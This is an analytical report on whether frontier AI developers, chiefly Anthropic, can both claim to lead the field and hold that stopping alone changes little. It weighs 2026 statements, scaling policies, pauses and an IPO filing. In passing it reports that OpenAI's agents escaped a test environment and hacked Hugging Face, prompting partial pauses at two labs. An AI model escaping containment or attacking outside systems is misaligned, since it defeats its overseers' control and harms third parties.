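# Can an AI developer lead the field and also be replaceable?

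## What the two claims mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of them present themselves as leaders of the field and also hold that stopping alone would achieve little, because their rivals would carry on. These claims seem to conflict, since a leader would seem to be the company whose absence matters most. Whether they do depends on what the company means by leading and what it expects would stay the same if it stopped.

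Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put both claims in one document, *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. They also wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated pause because "it would change who the front-runner is" and little else. That remark makes sense only if the lab that pauses is in front. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted the awkwardness of Anthropic calling for a slowdown while it remained a front-runner.

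### Who builds frontier models, and with what

The *frontier* is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. It moves every few weeks, which makes it a poor basis for a statute, so California's legislature used a fixed amount of computing instead. Under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about four months. A company can exceed this threshold and still be well behind the best developers. The legislature foresaw this and told a state department to propose yearly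 updates, so that the term stays limited to developers "who are themselves at the frontier".

In October 2026, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* named four main contenders: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Meta also builds large models, as do Chinese firms such as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Three of the four contenders released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November: Anthropic on the 9th, Google on the 10th and OpenAI on the 17th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

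Building a model of this kind takes chips, researchers, methods and money. Chips are the largest expense. Anthropic spent $12.65 billion on operations in 2025, including $7.33 billion on the computing capacity that trains and runs its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Its revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion, so investors had to cover the difference. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites the company's stock-market filing as showing that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and employed only about 5,300 people by the end of September.

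Methods are harder to count. They include the design of the model, the preparation of its training data and the small tricks that make a large training run work. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that until late 2024 much of America's advantage over China came from chips, data and capital. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and the competition shifted towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could compete on better terms. The source of a lead matters for this report because rivals can copy a method in months, while a shortage of chips may hold them back for longer.

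### Four ways to claim leadership

A *leadership claim* is a developer's statement that it is at or near the front of the field. The claim can be about the developer's rank, how many months ahead it is, its position in one domain, or its influence on safety and policy.

Rank is the easiest measure of leadership to check, but the least useful for predicting what would happen if the developer stopped. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, in November 2026, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A developer in first place may be a year ahead or only a week ahead. First place also tends to be brief. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all sell paid models, has kept market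 leadership for long.

The *lead* is the number of months between one developer reaching a capability level and the next developer reaching it. Not all published figures compare companies. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models, so this estimate doesn't measure the gap between them.

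A developer may also lead in one domain and trail in others. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Such a result supports a claim about computer security but is weak evidence about other domains, such as drug design. International Business Times Australia likewise distinguishes a lead on a public benchmark from a lead in revenue or in distribution, and says that none of the four contenders has defined winning.

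The claim to influence treats a place at the front as a means of promoting safety. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described Anthropic's belief that a company cannot lead on safety through theory and white papers alone, but must also build advanced models. Dubach explains the reasoning in a May 2026 essay on his personal site. A lab at the frontier can hire the best safety researchers and speak to policymakers with credibility, and rivals who see its safety practices working will copy them. None of this requires first place, so a company in a close third could make the same argument.

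At least one episode fits the claim that a developer can lead the field. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly promised to do the same. But both companies had just had a series of embarrassing security incidents, and Altman may have been responding to those rather than following Anthropic's example.

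### Four things that might stay the same

A *replaceability claim* is a developer's statement that others would do what it does if it stopped, so that stopping would change little or nothing. "Little or nothing" can refer to any of these:

- whether anyone builds a given capability at all;
- when it arrives;
- who builds it first;
- how carefully they do the work.

The weaker claim is that someone else would build the capability anyway. It requires only one other developer able and willing to build it, and it can be true even if the capability arrives years later. The claim that the date would stay the same is much stronger, because it requires a rival who would have built the capability just as soon.

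A sole leader can hardly claim that stopping would make no difference to who builds the technology. If the front-runner stops and its rivals do not, another developer takes the lead, as Anthropic concedes. For some people, this change matters most. A common worry in the United States is that an American pause would hand the advantage to a Chinese lab, and someone with that worry may care more about which country's lab wins than about when the technology is built.

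Developers tend to argue that they are not replaceable when it comes to carefulness. Anthropic warned that a slowdown which lets "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. The LessWrong forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* grants that it sounds plausible that the future would look worse if Anthropic gave up the lead, because Anthropic seems to be the most safety-concerned lab. A company that reasons this way is claiming that others could take its place in building AI but would be less careful. That position may be coherent, but it is very different from "stopping would change nothing", and it needs evidence that the company is more careful than whoever would replace it.

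Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company has said that safety took 6% of its AI research and development computing power in one sample week in July 2026. Whether that is a lot depends on the share its rivals give to safety.

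All four depend on a prediction about how rivals would respond, and people who follow the field disagree about it. "Elon Musk would never slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American. The discussion at *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* includes the opposite suggestion, that Musk, who has often called superintelligence dangerous, might cooperate if someone got really serious about pausing. Both are guesses about one man's temperament. If the second is right, a stop by one company might lead another to stop too.

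Whether the two claims are consistent depends on how large a lead the developer claims and how soon it says others would replace it. A developer could consistently say, "Our model ranks first, and if we stopped, someone else would build its successor within a year or so." A company can rank first with a rival close behind, and the statement allows for a delay. But if a developer said, "We are a year ahead of everyone, and if we stopped, the next advance would come just as soon," it would be contradicting itself unless something would speed its rivals up enormously, because they would have to make up a year without delaying the next advance.

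### From a lead to a delay

*Counterfactual delay* is how much later the frontier would reach a given level if one developer paused or did not exist. *Catch-up time* is how long a follower would need to reach the level where a leader stopped.

In a simple case, the lead, the catch-up time and the counterfactual delay are all the same length. If company A reaches some level in January and company B is on course to reach it in May, A's lead is four months. A would have reached the next level in July, but it stops in January. If B keeps its pace, it catches up with A in May and reaches the next level in November, four months later than A would have.

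Real cases are more complicated, partly because B may have been learning from A. *Spillover* is progress that followers owe to the leader, through publications, imitation, model outputs, departing staff or proof that something works. Arbel and Tokson give examples of most of these. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and of training their own models on the answers.

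Their main example is o1. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released the model in September 2024, but competitors could tell from the release alone that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. The timing suggests that the release helped DeepSeek, but it doesn't show how long DeepSeek would have taken without it, particularly as researchers had long suspected that the approach would work. Arbel and Tokson also grant that some technologies spread slowly, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, whose makers have kept their leads for decades.

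In the invented case, spillover from A's existing work could still let B catch up by May. After that, B would have no one to learn from and might need until the following January to reach the next level, which would make the delay six months rather than four.

*Reallocation*, the movement of a stopped developer's chips, staff, customers and funding to its rivals, shortens the delay. With A's engineers and data centres, B might reach the next level by September, cutting the delay to two months. A competitor already holds some of these chips. Anthropic has agreed to pay Musk's company up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity, over terms that run into 2029. The filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* calls the company SpaceXAI. If Anthropic stopped needing that capacity, the rival would still have the machines and could presumably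 find a use for them once the contracts allowed it.

### Exit, pause and withheld release

The strength of these effects depends on the kind of stop a developer makes. *Unilateral restraint* is a developer's decision to slow, pause or withhold without waiting for rivals. A permanent exit from frontier work goes further. It causes the most reallocation, because the company's researchers look for other jobs, its customers switch to other models and its investors put their money elsewhere.

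In a temporary pause, the company stops some or all development but intends to resume. It keeps its staff and chips, and rivals gain little besides time. There are two recent examples, both partial. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then became the second leading lab to disclose that it had temporarily paused some advanced training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Both companies were releasing new products again in the first week of October. These short pauses are weak evidence about what would happen if either company left the field.

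Withholding a release is different, because the developer has already built the model. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities. In September, OpenAI held back a new model that had done poorly in safety evaluations, the Los Angeles Times reported. A release can also be partial, as with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to security customers it has approved. California's lawmakers also distinguished between building and releasing a model in SB 53. AGORA's copy defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties for use, but it also requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

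Withholding a model does little to slow progress at the frontier because its developer can still use it internally. In March 2026, the month before the public heard of Mythos, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and the gain over its previous model must have been smaller still. Even so, Anthropic was already using Mythos to help build its successors while outsiders had no access to it. Withholding does reduce spillover, since rivals have no outputs to train on, although announcing that the model exists may be enough to show them that it can be built.

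## What developers have said in public

In 2026, Anthropic and its chief executive made three predictions about what would happen if one company stopped: rivals would build the same systems almost as soon, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and a different company would lead. Any one of these could be right even if the others are wrong. Leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have commented more briefly, and some of what they said conflicts with these predictions.

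### Predictions about timing

The boldest statement about timing comes from Amodei, who wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." By "it" he meant what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work on its own for indefinite periods and run in many copies at once. "Nearly" implies some delay, but he didn't say how much in that passage, so he could have meant a few weeks or several months.

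His reason was that the recipe is simple. He wrote that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and raw computation, and that its creation was probably inevitable once humanity had invented the transistor. He made the same argument about countries. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no way to talk them out of it, because the technology has economic and military value and there is no way to enforce an agreement. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable".

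In the next paragraph, however, Amodei described a way to slow part of the field. Democracies could deny authoritarian countries chips and the equipment for making them, hold them back for a few years, and "spend" the time on building powerful AI more carefully. The two passages are consistent, because even a simple method for building powerful AI requires chips. But the second limits the first, since only the few companies that already have enough chips could replace Anthropic "nearly as fast". Amodei clearly thought a lead of a few years was worth having and could be used to make AI safer. He didn't consider there whether one company could use a lead of a few months in the same way.

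In the same essay, Amodei also made a claim of leadership based on Anthropic's influence on other companies. In a passage thezvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he described Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles and values, as a core innovation, and said that other companies had since adopted aspects of it. He also wrote that some companies had shown "a disturbing negligence" over the sexualisation of children in today's models, which made him doubt that they would deal with the danger of AI systems acting on their own. By his account, then, rivals would develop AI almost as fast as Anthropic, but some would be less careful.

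Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, may hold a similar view. Semafor reported that he and Amodei had both suggested that no single AI company could slow development without input from regulators. This is a paraphrase, and it could mean that a company couldn't slow down because its investors and customers would desert it. It is a claim about replaceability only if it means that a company could slow down but the field would carry on at the same speed without it.

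After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His prediction was about the whole field, and he did not claim that xAI in particular was leading or replaceable.

### Predictions about who would set the pace

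Anthropic used to promise that it would stop in certain circumstances, whatever its rivals did. In September 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company sorted AI capabilities into levels, attached safeguards to each, and committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling got ahead of its safety procedures.

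Anthropic removed that pledge on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. In the introduction, the company blamed a collective action problem, because the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. The company argued that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while the rest carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, so pausing could leave the world less safe.

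This claim is about carefulness rather than timing. It assumes that rivals are less careful and that a pause would last long enough to damage the company's safety research. A company that stopped training new models for two months would still have its staff, its chips and its existing models to study. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", but thought it was likely enough to prepare for. So it gave up a standing commitment because of a forecast of its competitors' behavior.

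In a post published on the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons, and these had less to do with competitors:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
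- The political climate had turned against regulation, and government action on AI safety had moved slowly.
- Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft by the most capable states as "currently not possible".

The last reason is strong, because a company that promises to pause until it meets a standard it cannot meet alone has promised to pause indefinitely. Anthropic could have kept the promise by setting easier standards, but said that doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy. A developer could accept this reasoning and still think that its own pause would delay the frontier considerably. The competitive reason was nevertheless prominent in the company's explanation to the press. Semafor reported that one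 executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic promised to delay development and deployment on its own if it was clearly ahead. The promise applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Such a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic would then hold back until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The promise implies that Anthropic thinks its own restraint could matter in some cases.

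Anthropic did not define "soon" or "significant" in months, and it will judge for itself whether the conditions are met. Clear evidence about competitors may also be hard to get. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos before the public had heard of it, and a rival could be just as far along without Anthropic knowing. The company might therefore have a large lead but lack the evidence that would oblige it to wait.

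The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors. One promise applies if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic would then match them, and delay if it had to. Neither this promise nor the other covers a close rival with weak safeguards, the case the company worried about in its introduction.

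The February policy also set out how Anthropic may use the replaceability claim in its decisions, which companies rarely put in writing. In what Anthropic calls "marginal risk analysis," the company argues that its own models add relatively little risk, given the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. If it relies partly on this argument to go ahead when risk across the industry is high, it must publish a report on what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision, though it may redact parts. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the decision without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

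In the same document, Anthropic discussed AI that could automate the work of top research teams. It wrote that it broadly expected "to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks from AI", but that it could not guarantee the safety of such advanced systems unilaterally. This claim to lead in carefulness supports the company's argument that whoever replaced it would be worse, but it does not cover how far ahead Anthropic's models are.

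### Predictions about who would lead

By June 2026 the emphasis had moved to who would lead. In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark wrote that a lone pause would change the front-runner but would not create "the wider deliberative process that is currently missing", meaning a way for governments, other companies and the public to decide together how fast to go. They did not estimate how long such a pause would hold up progress at the frontier, so someone who cared mainly about when more advanced AI arrives could accept everything they wrote and still want Anthropic to stop.

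They also described what would persuade the company to pause. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. Someone would have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Cheating would be tempting because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. If labs could check on each other, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause along with the other frontier developers. That is weaker than a promise, but more specific than anything in Amodei's January essay, where he had dismissed substantial slowing altogether.

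Some figures in the June report give reason to doubt that Anthropic is easy to replace. The company regularly asks its models to make a small AI training program run faster. In May 2025 its best model made the program about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warned against reading these numbers as real-world gains in training speed. But if its unreleased models do speed up its research, rivals without equally good ones should fall further behind. The claim that rivals would soon replace Anthropic then depends on their having tools that are nearly as good.

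On the evening the report came out, Clark went on CNN and compared AI development to driving. "All I have is a gas pedal," he said, according to Quartz (2026). "I don't have a brake pedal." Taken literally, this contradicts the report, in which he and Favaro wrote that a lab could pause immediately. He presumably meant that the industry has no brake, but a listener could easily conclude that Anthropic was unable to stop, when it had decided that stopping alone would achieve too little.

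In September, Amodei reversed part of his January position. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build more advanced AI and because OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face. A slower pace would give companies time to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), on understanding how the models work internally, and on testing.

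He still held that one company can do little alone. The three steps he proposed were access for outside evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to taking only the first by itself. The evaluators could check whether the company followed its safety practices and could report incidents, but their presence would not in itself slow anything down. Anthropic would slow down only with others.

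Amodei also repeated a version of the replaceability claim, writing that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Humanity loses the benefits only if nobody builds the technology or it arrives much later, and authoritarian powers gain only if they build it when others don't. Neither case describes what would happen if one American company stopped and its American rivals carried on. The June report is much closer to that situation, since it described the main effect of a lone pause as another company taking the lead.

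### Statements that one company's example matters

Some of the same leaders have said that one company's actions can change what others do. The clearest example is Anthropic's post on the February policy. The company wrote that its first Responsible Scaling Policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. It added that some companies had also introduced filters similar to its own against bioweapon-related requests, and that governments had drawn on these voluntary standards in writing laws. GovAI also regards such frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

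The order of events fits Anthropic's account, but it doesn't prove that the first policy caused the others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may already have been working on their own frameworks. A company also gives up much less by writing a policy than by stopping a training run, so rivals might copy a policy but not a pause. Even the less demanding measures may not last. In January Amodei worried that companies could fall into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each saves money by removing its bioweapon filters and all end up less safe. Still, if Anthropic claims that its example led two of its largest rivals to follow within months, it cannot easily assume that a pause would have no influence on them unless it explains why only less demanding measures spread.

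Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has gone furthest in this direction. In a statement quoted on 6 September in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace," he wrote, until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Unlike Favaro and Clark, he did not make a slowdown conditional on everyone else joining. Some company has to go first if voluntary slowdowns are to become common, and Pachocki evidently didn't think that would be pointless.

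Sam Altman answered Amodei's essay a few days later in a post on X. He matched the promise on evaluators, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said that pacing had been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks, Outlook India reported. He did not claim that OpenAI was leading or that others would replace it. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautioned that neither Altman's post nor Musk's reply, "Dario is right," amounted to full support for the plan. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says Hassabis also backed the proposal, but does not list Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the supporters.

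OpenAI's earlier statements about self-improving AI fit neither claim. In December 2025, the company described such AI as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). After Anthropic's June report, OpenAI wrote that it also saw "early signs" of self-improvement in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. If researchers share methods as well as warnings about self-improvement, spillover increases and every developer becomes easier to replace.

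In November, Amodei (2026) put more weight on the choices of individual developers than he had before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argued that the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and rejected the idea that it is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The risk depends, in his view, on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He wrote that "the 'how' matters enormously" because a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI.

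This argument is weaker if many developers can build powerful AI, because one careful developer makes only its own models safer. A single model from a careless competitor could still be enough to cause a catastrophe. For Anthropic's care to protect people from other companies' models, those companies must copy its practices, governments must impose them, or its safety research must prove useful to everyone. Amodei's case for staying at the frontier therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's influence, and the best evidence for that influence comes from Anthropic itself. In the same essay, he proposed principles for legislation, which would reduce the need to rely on example.

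### Which statements contain both claims

The two claims form a true pair only if the same speaker makes both in one document. If they come from different documents or different people, or if one is missing, the pair is only apparent. The table applies this test to the main statements of 2026.

| Date | Speaker | Claim to lead | Claim that others would carry on | True pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
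| January | Amodei | Rivals adopted aspects of Anthropic's training method | Others would build it "nearly as fast" | Yes |
| Reported after the February policy change | Hassabis, in Semafor's paraphrase | None | No company can slow development without regulators | No |
| 24 February | Anthropic | Expects to lead in practices that reduce risk | Developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" | Yes |
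| 4 June | Favaro and Clark, for Anthropic | Front-runner, by implication | A lone pause mainly changes who leads | Yes |
| September | Pachocki, quoted by Sloan | None | None; hopes for voluntary slowdowns | No |
| September | Amodei | Seeks to make companies compete on safety | Not building may leave AI to authoritarian powers | Doubtful |
| September | Altman, reported by Outlook India | None | None; supports pacing | No |
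| September | Musk, reported by Outlook India | None | Research is unlikely to slow | No |

Three of the eight statements make both claims, and all three come from Anthropic. Amodei's September essay is doubtful because he described an ambition to influence other companies rather than a position at the front, and because his warning concerned authoritarian powers rather than rival companies. The other four lack at least one of the claims. It would be unfair to conclude that only Anthropic thinks this way, because it has published long documents on the subject, while Altman and Musk were replying to an essay in posts on X, where there is little room to make even one of the claims.

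None of the three true pairs combines a claim by the company to a long lead in months with a claim that stopping would cause no delay. Amodei made the strongest claim about timing in January, but the leadership he claimed then was influence over how others train their models. In June, Anthropic implied that it was in front, but claimed only that a lone pause would achieve much less than a joint one. A critic can produce a flat contradiction only by combining the timing from January with the ranking from June and adding a long lead that appears in neither document.

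It is still fair to read the two statements together, because the leadership of one company made both within five months, and a company should be able to defend both at once. Anthropic could say that it leads narrowly and that a rival would soon catch up, but it has not said how long that would take.

### Critics and the companies' answers

Many critics object less to the logic than to who benefits from it. Days after the September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes the dangers of AI worse. But he pointed out that Amodei's company "is currently winning that AI race". Anthropic had made a profit two quarters in a row, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf did not think that such a company should decide how the industry restrains itself. He also rejected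 the premise that AI will advance whatever anyone does. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he wrote, arguing that regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

The timing of the June report attracted similar suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a share offering days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Fortune (2026) mentioned the same valuation alongside the call for an industry-wide pause. Quartz had already called Amodei's January essay "a positioning statement" by a man warning about a gold rush he was helping to lead. After the September essay, the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused the United States of trying to hold back China's AI development and protect its own monopoly, according to Alberto.

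A close date is weak evidence of a motive. Some investors may admire a company that says its product is powerful enough to need restraining, but others may worry that it will one day stop selling that product. The companies' incentives are better evidence. The leader would keep its place if every developer paused together but lose it by pausing alone, so a leader that cared only about money would oppose pausing alone and might welcome a joint pause, which is what Anthropic has done. But a leader that cared only about safety would say the same thing if it believed that less careful rivals would overtake it. An outsider therefore cannot infer Anthropic's motive from its statements.

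Other critics accept that Amodei is sincere but object to how he uses the replaceability claim. Thezvi broadly liked the January essay and found it consistent with Amodei's earlier views, but he read the ending as a commitment to keep racing, excused by the argument that others would go ahead regardless. He complained that Amodei did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down later if needed. He also quoted Harlan Stewart, who accused Anthropic of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said people should assume the situation might be very dangerous until they had enough evidence that it wasn't. In the January essay, Amodei wrote that much stronger action would have to wait for stronger evidence of imminent danger.

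In June, Anthropic said that it wanted the world to have the option of pausing and would help build the systems that a credible pause would need. This partly answers Thezvi's complaint about capacity. Stewart's objection still stands. Even if rivals would carry on, a company has to decide how much danger would justify stopping and who has to prove that the danger exists.

In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could in theory stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), which thought the criticism had merit. The signatories could fairly answer that each company can stop only its own work. But that answer is weaker because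 so many of them work for the labs that would have to agree, and weaker still if only a few companies matter. Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, an agreement between those two companies might achieve much of what the statement asked the government to arrange.

Government help may also be slow to arrive. Donald Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reported. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A developer that will slow down only as part of a wider arrangement may therefore not slow down for a long time.

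Amodei has answered the charge of self-interest several times. In September he wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", and that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". In January he pointed out that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He also said that people had warned him that speaking up on policy could bring the company unfavourable treatment, but that its valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been doing so. That rise makes it hard to see how speaking up had harmed the company.

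These answers concern the company's motives, and a company with excellent motives can still misjudge what its rivals would do. The conditions under which Anthropic says it would hold back are more useful: a significant lead at a very high level of capability, competitors whose safeguards are better than its own, or a pause that other frontier developers join and everyone can verify. Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has such a lead, and nobody has yet built a way to verify such a pause.

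## What developers tell investors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it has to file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is a different kind of evidence from an essay or an interview because investors can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if a registration statement misstates or leaves out an important fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A chief executive runs much less risk if he wrongly predicts in an essay how fast his rivals will catch up.

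The SEC does not vouch for the contents of Anthropic's filing. On the cover, Anthropic says that no regulator has judged its accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime. SEC staff do read the drafts, however, and may ask a company to substantiate its business claims or say more about its risks, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June, amended it five times before the public filing, and was still revising it on 17 November. The shares, issued at $83, began trading two days later, as Ingram reported in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (2026).

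The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) describes an S-1 as part box-checking and part sales pitch. The pitch is mostly in the business section, where a company wants to look strong but risks a lawsuit if it claims something it can't support. In the risk section, it has good reason to list every danger it can think of, because investors have a weaker case if the company warned them. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A warning that rivals may catch up is therefore weak evidence that the company expects them to. Figures on revenue and customers are better evidence, because an error in them is easier to prove.

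### Anthropic's place at the front

Anthropic told investors, almost in passing, that it was at the frontier. In a draft IPO filing seen by Reuters in September, it wrote that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). This is a leadership claim, because "remaining" implies that Anthropic is already there. But several companies can be at the frontier together, and the phrase doesn't give a lead in months.

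Hindustan Times read the public version of the prospectus as also suggesting that Anthropic was the company best placed to deal with the risks of AI, with a "different approach from that of a typical company". Anthropic tells the public something similar.

Anthropic also warned that the differences between advanced models may narrow, Yeni Şafak reported. Prices suggest that customers already have alternatives. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Cheaper computing may explain some of these cuts, but a company with no close competitors would have had less reason to pass the savings on.

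The third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of what happens when a developer's advantage fades. thezvi thinks Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for a time, because users disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown by 145% in the second quarter. In the third it grew by 47%, from $11.6 billion to about $17.0 billion, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). Some people attribute the slowdown to the season rather than the models. Either way, revenue kept growing quickly, so a few months of weaker models did not drive customers away in large numbers.

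### The cost of holding back

Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that working safely "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits, Yeni Şafak reported. Anthropic added that the wider industry may not adopt similar measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If safety work does slow Anthropic down, an equally strong but less careful rival would gain on it even without a pause. That supports the company's public argument that whoever replaced it might be faster and less careful. But risk sections describe what could happen, and the quoted sentence includes no estimate of how long the delay might be.

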